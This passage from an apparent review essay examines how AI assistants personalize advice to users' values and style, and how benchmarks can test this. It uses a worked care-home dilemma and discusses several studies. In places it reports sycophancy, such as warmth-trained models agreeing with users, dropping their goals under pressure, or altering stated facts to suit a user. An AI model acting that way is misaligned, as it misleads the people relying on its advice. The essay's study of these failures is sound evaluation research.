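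Limiting personalization to style would avoid some of these dangers, but not flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* cites a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. The effect may be smaller or absent when a user picks a warmer tone from a menu, since that is different from training, but companies can't assume that a setting is harmless because it only changes style.

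### Personalization within bounds

Kirk and colleagues distinguish personalization of communication style, of values, and of knowledge about the user, and argue that each should be possible within limits. Users could have almost complete freedom over tone, so a rude or sarcastic assistant would be acceptable. An assistant could also express different political views to different users, but only within the limits of liberal democratic values. A fascist or racist assistant would not be acceptable.

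They propose three levels of control. Laws would set restrictions that nobody can remove, such as a ban on terrorist content. Companies could add their own restrictions, as well as requirements for what the assistant must do. For example, a company could require it to present several viewpoints whenever someone asks whether cannabis should be legal, whatever that user thinks. Within these limits, users would choose how their assistant behaves.

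The proposal makes clear who decides, but it leaves the hardest cases open. Neither answer to the care-home question breaks the law, and both are well within liberal democratic values. A company could let the assistant advise the daughter according to her own sense of duty, or require it to give both sides every time. The proposal permits either, so the company still has to decide whether adapting to values is a good idea.

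### Defaults and facts

An assistant that does not adapt to its users' values still favours some values in its default answers, as the secular lean of reward models illustrates. Kirk and colleagues call ordinary training on human feedback "implicit personalisation", because it fits a model to the people who supplied the feedback. In one early project, five contractors provided half the data, and in another, about 20 workers provided 80%. A religious user whose assistant never adapts may therefore get advice that reflects the values of the people who supplied the feedback rather than their own.

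This is a good reply to the claim that personalizing only style keeps values out, but it doesn't show that an assistant should adapt to each user. A company could instead make the default more balanced. That would work well for a question about cannabis law but less well for the daughter, who has to do something about her mother by the end of the month and may get no advice from a fair list of considerations on each side.

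Another reply is that an assistant can respect a person's priorities without changing what it says is true. To see how, suppose each option *a* has a score *c<sub>k</sub>*(*a*) for how well it does on consideration *k*, and user *u* gives that consideration a weight *w<sub>uk</sub>*. The option's overall value for the user is

$$U_u(a) = \sum_k w_{uk}\,c_k(a)$$

The scores below are invented for the two ways of caring for the mother:

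| | Family care | Daughter's independence | Mother's safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother moves in | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Care home | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The elder sister gives family care a weight of 0.6 and the other considerations 0.2 each, so moving in gets a score of 0.72 and the care home 0.46. The younger sister gives independence 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, so moving in gets 0.48 and the care home 0.74. The assistant can give them different advice while telling both that the care home is safer.

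If the elder sister insists that her mother would be just as safe in the spare room, her claim is about *c*, not *w*. A sycophantic assistant would agree and raise the 0.6. An honest one would correct her but could still adapt to her values and recommend moving in, because the 0.72 already includes the lower safety score.

Facts and values don't always separate so neatly. Someone has to choose which considerations go in the table, and in a short answer that choice may decide the outcome. Users have priorities, but they also make moral claims. If the elder sister says that any daughter who uses a care home is selfish, statistics can't settle whether she is right. The grader in *From Preference Data to Personalization* gives religious and value-based claims a separate label instead of treating them as true or false. That is sensible for measuring sycophancy, but it doesn't resolve whether an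 assistant should agree with such claims. People who think moral claims can be mistaken will also worry that an assistant that adopts each user's weights will sometimes help people act wrongly.

Adapting to a user's values can require agreeing with the user less. Kelley and Riedl wrote 250 scenarios in which a user's long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference, such as wanting to avoid injury but also to take on extreme workouts. When a simulated user kept pushing for the preference, the model abandoned the goal significantly more often if the user's arguments drew on personal experience than if they were generic. The conflict between goal and preference is close to Frankfurt's distinction between what people want and which desires they want to act on. An assistant that served the user's values would sometimes have to refuse the user's requests, whereas one based only on recent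 choices might have no reason to refuse.

How the assistant learns users' values also matters. If users state their values themselves, and can read and delete what the assistant has stored, the danger of stereotyping is much smaller, though the records remain sensitive. PRISM participants were divided on whether a model should reflect their values, so an opt-in setting would suit this range of views better than adapting to everyone or to no one.

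### What each position asks of a benchmark

If assistants should adapt only their style, style benchmarks measure the right kind of adaptation, but they need a second test to check that nothing else changes. Personalized Soups did not include one, so its model's contradictory answers about bananas did not lower the model's score. A proper test would change a user's profile and check that the facts, the stance and the main recommendation stayed the same.

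An ordinary accuracy score on value pairs can't distinguish an assistant that deliberately gives the two sisters the same advice from one that answers at random. In the experiment by Ghate and colleagues, GPT-4.1-Mini had the full profile but did not reason step by step, and its total score was almost the same as that of a judge that follows style perfectly and ignores values. If assistants were meant to adapt only to style, that score could be mistaken for near-perfect behaviour, even though the model was supposed to use the user's values and often failed to.

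A benchmark for the position Kirk and colleagues defend would need cases in which advice should change with the user's values, cases in which the assistant should state the same facts even if the user dislikes them, and cases in which it should refuse to adapt at all. A single average would be misleading because a model that always agreed with the user would do well on the first kind of case and badly on the other two.

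If assistants should adapt to values in general, a style benchmark leaves out most of what matters. Satisfaction ratings would not measure it either, since the investors rated the AI about the same whether or not it had used details of their lives to persuade them. Users would have to judge for themselves whether the advice reflected their values, preferably after seeing the case for the other side.

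## Designs that test whether a model serves different values

A test of whether a model serves people with different values needs questions on which those values lead to different advice, and users with measured priorities. Each answer in a pair should also be better for some users. If one answer is better for everyone, a model can pick it without knowing anything about the user.

### Scenarios that put two values in tension

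Poole and Jahanbakhsh built such questions from the 19-value version of Schwartz's theory, which has four groups of values: openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement (such as power and achievement) and self-transcendence (such as caring and concern for nature). They paired values from different groups, which are more likely to conflict, and had language models write about a dozen first-person stories for each of 132 pairs. Each story ends with an open question and comes with two short answers, one for each value. Language models also checked that both answers were defensible, that neither was worded more persuasively, and that each clearly expressed its intended value. The final set has 1,501 scenarios. In one, the narrator has been offered a six-month residency to produce a series on street vendors, but coordinates medicine deliveries for three older neighbours and gives a sister's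 newborn twins their late bottle.

The users' priorities come from a nationally representative sample of 959 Americans who filled in the 57-item questionnaire. Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose 152 of their profiles, eight for each of the 19 values that could rank first, selecting them to be as different from one another as possible. This ensures that unusual priorities appear, but average results don't estimate how well a method would serve the American public, because people who put power first count as much as people who put caring first, who are surely more common.

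Users sometimes ask chatbots such questions, but not often. Of the 10,000 WildChat requests in the paper's sample, 92 asked for personal advice, and 23 of those contained a tension between values. Those 23 are the 25% of advice requests reported earlier (95% interval 17% to 35%), or about one in 435 of all requests in the sample. The count leaves out tensions that emerge later in a conversation or inside other tasks.

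A profile of 19 values is too much for most questions, so the method first selects the values that matter to this user for this query:

$$s_v = u_v \cdot r_v$$

Here *u<sub>v</sub>* is how much more or less the user cares about value *v* than about their other values on average, and *r<sub>v</sub>* is the value's relevance to the query, which a language model sets at 0, 0.5 or 1. The two values with the highest *s<sub>v</sub>* become the targets. With invented numbers for the two sisters and the care-home question, it works like this:

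| Value | Relevance *r* | Elder's *u* | Elder's *s* | Younger's *u* | Younger's *s* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caring | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Tradition | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.9 | −0.45 |
| Self-directed action | 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Personal security | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Preservation of nature | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The elder sister's targets are caring and tradition, and the younger's are self-directed action and caring. Nature is the elder's strongest value, but it isn't a target because it isn't relevant to the question. The prompt also lists up to two relevant values that the user ranks below their own average, with an instruction to let the targets override them. Here that is self-directed action for the elder and tradition for the younger.

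Taken literally, the rule can select an irrelevant value as a target, because irrelevant values always score zero, which is higher than any negative score. In advice about a care home, for example, the second target could be something like nature if the user cares little about all but one of the relevant values. Dropping every value with zero relevance before ranking would fix this.

### What each kind of information adds

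In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B answered held-out scenarios for each profile. Poole and Jahanbakhsh instructed it in every prompt to give a clear recommendation in two to four sentences, which kept length roughly constant. GPT-4o-mini then rated how strongly each answer expressed each value, and the researchers computed the rank correlation between those ratings and the user's priorities, using only the values relevant to the scenario. A correlation of 1 means the answer's emphasis matches the user's ranking exactly, and 0 means no relation. GPT-4o separately scored how well the reasoning supported the recommendation.

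| What the model had | Rank correlation with the user's priorities | Logic (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, party and ethnicity | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| Full value profile | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Activation steering | 0.34 | 3.46 |
| Trained adapters | 0.38 | 3.70 |
| Steering and selected values | 0.48 | 3.16 |
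| Adapters and selected values | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Activation steering adds a direction for each target value to the model's internal state while it writes. Each adapter is a small set of extra weights for one value, trained on pairs of answers in which only one expresses that value. Both methods apply the selected values even where the prompt doesn't mention them.

Demographic details added almost nothing, including for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.067 with them and 0.064 without. This is a problem for benchmarks whose personas consist mainly of age, location and gender, because a model can adapt to all three without giving answers that fit the user's values any better.

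The selected values beat the full profile by 0.08, although the full profile contains more information. An ablation suggests that the gain came from telling the model which relevant values had lower priority, rather than simply from leaving out irrelevant ones. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh removed the line about lower-priority values, the correlation fell from 0.363 to 0.295, about what the full profile achieved in the main experiment. Naming only the two most important relevant values was therefore no better than supplying all 19, though this comparison is approximate because the two runs differed in size. It makes sense that lower-priority values help in a dilemma, since any recommendation has to sacrifice something.

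Results also varied with the user's top value. For users who put dominance first, the correlation rose from −0.04 with no personalization to 0.41 with the best method, a gain of 0.45. For those who put nature first, it rose from 0.24 to 0.61, a gain of 0.37. Steering therefore moved the answers at least as far for the dominance group, which ended up worse served because it started further behind. Poole and Jahanbakhsh conclude that self-enhancement values are the hardest to steer towards, probably because they run against the model's caring and cautious defaults. That conclusion fits the final correlations but not the gains. A benchmark should report both the gain and the final level, because either alone would mislead.

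Human readers saw a much smaller effect. In a separate study, 51 participants used a six-point scale to rate how strongly answers expressed particular values. Putting the selected values in the prompt raised the average rating for those values from 4.44 to 4.62, an increase that a user might not notice. Ratings for other values hardly changed. The study did not cover steering or the adapters, which probably produce more visible differences.

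### Making an impersonal answer score zero

A model that knew nothing about the user still scored 0.13, so part of every score in the table does not come from personalization. Many people share priorities, and a kind, sensible answer will suit most users to some degree. LLM judges also give credit to answers that only sound personalized. *APM*, the benchmark for style personalization, tested this by telling Qwen-3.5-27B to write as if it knew the user well, without giving it any information about them. A judge's rating of how personalized the answers were rose from 1.90 to 8.89 out of 10. When the judge could compare the answers with a description of a user, the rating still more than doubled, from 0.81 to 1.78.

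*APM* removes this credit by making the users' preferences arbitrary. Each simulated user has traits that show in how they write, such as enthusiasm, and preferences about how answers should sound, such as persuasive or gentle. A random table *C* links the two. In one run enthusiastic users want persuasive answers, and in another they want the opposite. If *a<sub>u</sub>* lists the user's traits and *J<sub>j</sub>*(*y*) is the judge's score for how far answer *y* shows quality *j*, the reward is

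$$r(u,y) = \sum_{j}\sum_{i} C_{ji}\, a_{u,i}\, J_j(y)$$

The theorem concerns an answer *y*<sub>0</sub> from a model that does not use the user's history. It assumes that every entry of *C* averages zero across runs, and that the researchers draw *C* independently of the user's traits, the prompt and the answer. Independence lets us split the expected value of each product:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[C_{ji}\,a_{u,i}\,J_j(y_0)\big] = \mathbb{E}[C_{ji}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[a_{u,i}\,J_j(y_0)\big] = 0 \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[a_{u,i}\,J_j(y_0)\big] = 0$$

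Every term in the sum is zero, so the expected reward is zero. This holds even if the judge is biased. If a judge gives every answer a 9 for persuasiveness, an answer earns +9 when the user wants persuasion and −9 when the user dislikes it, and each happens half the time. A model that wrote persuasively (scoring 9) for the first kind of user and plainly (scoring 3) for the second would average (9 − 3)/2 = 3. Under the slightly stronger condition that a user's preferences are as likely as their exact opposites, an impersonal model wins exactly half its comparisons, if ties count as half a win.

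The guarantee holds on average over all possible tables. The researchers used only ten, but an unpersonalized Qwen model still came close enough to even, with 1.04 wins per loss. The best practical method trained a classifier on 4,000 users to guess a new user's preference from two earlier prompts, then gave the model a matching style instruction. This method had 1.79 wins per loss, or 64% of the comparisons that had a winner. A model that was told the user's true preference won 74%.

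The method can't carry over to values unchanged. Suppose a random table matched people who value tradition with advice that favours autonomy. A model that gave advice perfectly suited to traditional values would then score zero on average, the same as a model that ignored the user. A value benchmark should test the link between what people value and which advice fits them, so randomizing that link would defeat the test's purpose.

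The proof, however, only needs some factor that averages zero and is independent of the answer. In a value benchmark, that factor can be the users. Let *ū<sub>v</sub>* be the average weight that the benchmark's users give to value *v*, and score each answer by

$$r(u,y) = \sum_v (u_v - \bar{u}_v)\, J_v(y)$$

If a model gives everyone the same answer, its average score over users is zero for each value, whatever the judge's biases. Say the elder sister is one point above the average on duty and the younger is one point below. An answer that the judge rates 5 for duty then scores +5 for the elder and −5 for the younger. Only a model that gives them different answers can score above zero. The centring that Poole and Jahanbakhsh used does not have this effect, because they subtracted each person's own average across values. A value that nearly everyone ranks highly therefore stays positive for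 nearly everyone, and a generically caring answer still gets a positive score.

This adaptation has two weaknesses. It ignores whatever people agree about, so an assistant that was equally cruel to everyone would also score zero, and designers would need a separate test to detect the cruelty. It also doesn't prevent stereotyping. If the older participants are more traditional, a model could score well by guessing values from age. Designers can prevent that by pairing participants who disagree but are similar in age, sex and region. They can also keep *APM*'s random table for style alone, so that a model can't infer from a traditional profile that the user wants formal prose.

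### When the text gives the answer away

The wording of two answers may reveal which one the benchmark counts as correct. *Personalized RewardBench* includes several checks for this problem. Each of its 2,830 questions comes with a list of points that a particular user wanted covered. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that covers the points and one that avoids them. On a five-point scale for how well the answers covered the points, people gave the first kind an average of at least 4.84 and the second kind less than 1.5.

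The researchers trained two simple classifiers to tell the good answers from the bad by style. The first used only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "but", and was right 61% to 65% of the time. The second used only features such as answer length, sentence length and punctuation, and was about as accurate. The researchers also used a language model to paraphrase every answer, which changed the average accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 percentage points.

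They conclude that the benchmark contains no exploitable stylistic shortcut, which is too strong. Style alone can't separate the answers reliably, but 65% accuracy is well above the 50% expected from guessing, and several of the reward models they tested scored below 65%. The paraphrase test is more convincing, at least for those six models. It shows that they weren't relying on particular words, though a paraphrase can preserve an answer's length and the order of its points.

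A bigger problem is that a model can often pick the right answer by common sense. The reward models whose scores are reported earlier saw no information about the user, yet Gemini-3-Flash was right at least 72% of the time. If only personal preference separated the answers, it should have scored about 50%. The researchers explain that what one user wants often overlaps with what anyone would want. For example, one person's list for a problem at work includes communicating with a supervisor, which most people would recommend anyway. The answers that avoid the user's points are also somewhat worse in general. On questions about society and culture, people rated them 4.30 for helpfulness, compared with 4.97 for the others.

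The underlying problem is that no user in the dataset prefers the bad answers. A designer can avoid this with the care-home question by showing both sisters the same two answers and recording opposite labels. The text is identical in both cases, so no property of it can predict the label. A model that ignores the user will get exactly half of these comparisons right, whether it judges by length, kindness or common sense.

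### Steering on several attributes

Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, came close to this arrangement by scoring the same pair of answers against many targets. They started from the Moral Integrity Corpus, in which chatbots answer questions from an internet forum. For each answer, three annotators had each written a moral rule of thumb, said whether the answer agreed with it, and chosen which of six moral foundations the rule involved: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity. For each rule, Adams and colleagues scored a foundation +1 if the rule involved it and the answer agreed with the rule, −1 if the rule involved it and the answer disagreed, and 0 otherwise. They then added up the three scores for each foundation and rescaled the total to run from 0 to 1.

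One question asks whether to end a relationship amicably or burn every bridge. The amicable answer scores 1 for care and 0.67 for loyalty, and the other scores 0 for both. For a user whose target is 1 on both, the amicable answer is correct because it is 0.33 away from the target, while the other is √2 ≈ 1.41 away. For a user whose target is 0 on both, the amicable answer is wrong. A full target sets one of seven levels for each of six foundations, so there are 7⁶ = 117,649 full targets. A model given no target did about as well as random choice on average, as it should in a test of personalization.

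The team did the same with HelpSteer2, a dataset with ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The most accurate method had a language model score both answers on each attribute, with worked examples as a guide, and then used a formula to pick the closer answer.

| Language model | Moral foundations | HelpSteer2 attributes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 58.1% | 59.0% |
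| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 58.9% | 68.4% |

The larger model was much better at steering on quality and style but barely better on morals. This suggests that values are harder, though the difference may also come from how the data was labeled. HelpSteer2's raters all scored the same five attributes, whereas each annotator of the moral data wrote their own rule, and any foundation that nobody mentioned counts as neutral. One annotator's choice moves a label by a sixth of the scale. We don't know how often a second set of annotators would produce the same labels, so we can't tell how many of the larger model's errors are due to the labels.

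Many of the targets also don't describe any actual person. Some require an answer that opposes care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity all at once, and some of the HelpSteer2 targets require an incorrect answer. The 152 profiles from Poole and Jahanbakhsh avoid this problem because each belongs to an actual person.

### Who decides which values an answer expresses

All of these designs depend on someone judging which values a text expresses, and people often disagree about this. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) trained 1,079 Americans on Schwartz's 19 values, tested their understanding, and then had them rate 5,211 social media posts for those values. The average rank correlation between two people rating the same post was 0.201. One post was about a football player who thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One reader explained that it is important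 to thank those who inspire us, which fits caring and dependability. Another read the post as a story about the player's success.

The figure overstates the disagreement. If two readers each see only one value in a post, but not the same one, their correlation is −0.06 even though they agree that 17 values are absent. The calculation also leaves out posts in which either reader saw no values, even when both agreed that there were none. And an answer that tells a daughter to take her mother in is more explicit about what it favours than a post about football.

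Still, the most disputed values were humility, caring and dependability, which is a problem for the care-home question because two of them are central to it. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement, self-direction and security, how strongly a person held the value predicted how readily they saw it in posts. A reader's own values can therefore affect how they score an answer written for somebody else.

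LLM raters don't obviously solve this. Off-the-shelf GPT-4o's agreement with individual people was 0.165, lower than their agreement with one another. Training it on 600 posts with high human agreement raised this to 0.294. Epstein and colleagues then adjusted its ratings to each person, using that person's answers to 25 calibration questions, which raised agreement to 0.334. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used GPT-4o-mini with instructions and examples. Across 3,060 ratings of the answers in their study, its ratings had a correlation of 0.48 with those of human readers, but this figure isn't comparable with those for posts because it pools many answers and values.

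A rater may also share the assumptions of the model that wrote the material. OpenAI's models wrote and checked the 1,501 scenarios, expanded the training examples for the adapters, and rated the results. If these models represent tradition narrowly, the adapters will learn that narrow version from the examples and the rater will rate it highly. Poole and Jahanbakhsh repeated the prompting experiments with Gemini writing the answers, which removes one possible source of favouritism, but OpenAI's models still supplied the scenarios and the ratings. *Personalized RewardBench* has a similar overlap. Gemini-3-Flash wrote both answers to each question, scored highest of the models tested, and was also the oracle used to show that the benchmark is solvable.

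The logic scores may contain a bias of this kind. With the selected values in the prompt, GPT-4o's scores averaged 3.68 for answers that served personal goals and 3.86 for answers that served other people. For the adapters combined with selected values, GPT-4o gave 3.41 and human readers gave 3.88. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that GPT-4o marked down the values themselves, although it was instructed not to. The human scores are a weak check on GPT-4o's because the readers agreed so little with one another about logic (a weighted kappa of 0.10).

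Poole and Jahanbakhsh did not use users' ratings because these mix values with everything else users notice about an answer. The reasons PRISM participants gave for their choices support that decision. Without users' judgments, though, a high correlation with someone's questionnaire does not show that the person would want the advice, especially since Yao and colleagues found that questionnaires barely predicted which value people put first in a particular situation. A benchmark therefore needs readers to say what an answer favours and users to say, separately, whether it suits them.

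### One item, built from the care-home question

To turn the question about the ageing mother into a test item, a designer could recruit adults with a living parent and ask them to fill in a value questionnaire and say whether they prefer short or long answers. The designer would then look for pairs who rank family duty and personal autonomy in opposite orders but are alike in age, sex, education and region, so that a model can't use demographics to tell them apart. Real opposites are better than a profile computed by reversing one person's values, which might not match any real person. Half the people in each value group should prefer short answers.

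The question keeps the facts of the original case and adds that the mother would accept either arrangement. Without that line, a participant who cares about autonomy might reject the care home on the mother's behalf.

The candidate answers have to differ in values and as little else as possible. Asking a model for several answers in one reply, as the Community Alignment team did, makes it likelier that some will favour each side. An editor then evens out the style:

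- Duty: "Have your mother move in with you. She cared for you when you needed it, and now she needs you. Try it for three months, with a paid carer while you work."
- Autonomy: "Help your mother move into a care home. You have your own life to lead, and she has hers too. Try it for three months, with a visit from you every weekend."

Each answer has three sentences and 32 words, gives one reason, and proposes a trial. Longer versions would add the same facts to both. Readers who don't know the purpose should rate both answers for warmth and confidence, since "now she needs you" may sound warmer than anything in the second answer. If readers find it warmer, the editor rewrites one of the answers.

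Before seeing any answers, participants rank the considerations that matter to them in this decision, much as in Re3Culture. They then choose between the two answers, and choose again two weeks later. The second choice shows how high a model could score. If 85% of participants make the same choice both times and their slips are independent, a model that correctly predicted everyone's settled preference would still match only about 92% of the recorded choices.

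The assistant sees participants' ranked values and their choices on other family questions, such as whether to take a job abroad or lend money to a brother, but not what they said about care. In those examples, the chosen answers should be short as often as long, to avoid the confounding of style and values that the Deep Value Benchmark introduces on purpose. Some human volunteers should make the same predictions from the same records. If they do no better than chance, we can learn little about the model from a low score. Distinguishing 60% accuracy from guessing takes about 200 independent choices, which should cover many questions.

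Picking an answer is only half of the test, since an assistant has to write its own. It therefore writes one for each of four kinds of user. Readers from both sides of the disagreement, who don't know whom an answer was for, rate every answer from −3 (strongly favours autonomy) to +3 (strongly favours duty). Made-up results might look like this:

| User | Average rating | Words |
| --- | --- | --- |
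| Duty, likes short answers | +2 | 45 |
| Duty, likes long answers | +1 | 205 |
| Autonomy, likes short answers | 0 | 35 |
| Autonomy, likes long answers | −1 | 195 |

The value score is the difference in ratings between the two duty users and the two autonomy users, or 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2 points. The style score is the difference in length between answers for users who like long answers and those who like short ones, or 200 − 40 = 160 words. The table also shows that asking for brevity changed the recommendation, a fault that neither score would detect. Users who like short answers got advice one point closer to duty than users who like long ones. Because the same readers rate all four answers, a reader who sees duty everywhere raises every rating without changing the differences between them. A model that wrote one answer for everybody would get a value score of zero. The participants then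 compare the answers written for their own type and for the opposite type, and judge separately which fits what matters to them and which is better advice.

The last check is whether personalization has changed the facts. In the earlier residency scenario, the user had said that covering for them would be a scramble and that some small but real harms could slip through. The answer written for a user who values achievement included the line "it seems that there are arrangements in place", so personalization had changed the facts as well as the priorities. Even adapting to a user's style can make answers less accurate. In *APM*, the method that best matched users' style lowered Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, from 81% to about 70%.

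For the care-home item, a checker would list every factual claim in the four answers, such as the risk of another fall or the price of a carer, and compare each claim with the question, outside evidence and the other three answers. The assistant may give the sisters different advice, but it fails the item if it tells the older sister that the spare room is safe and the younger one that it is dangerous.
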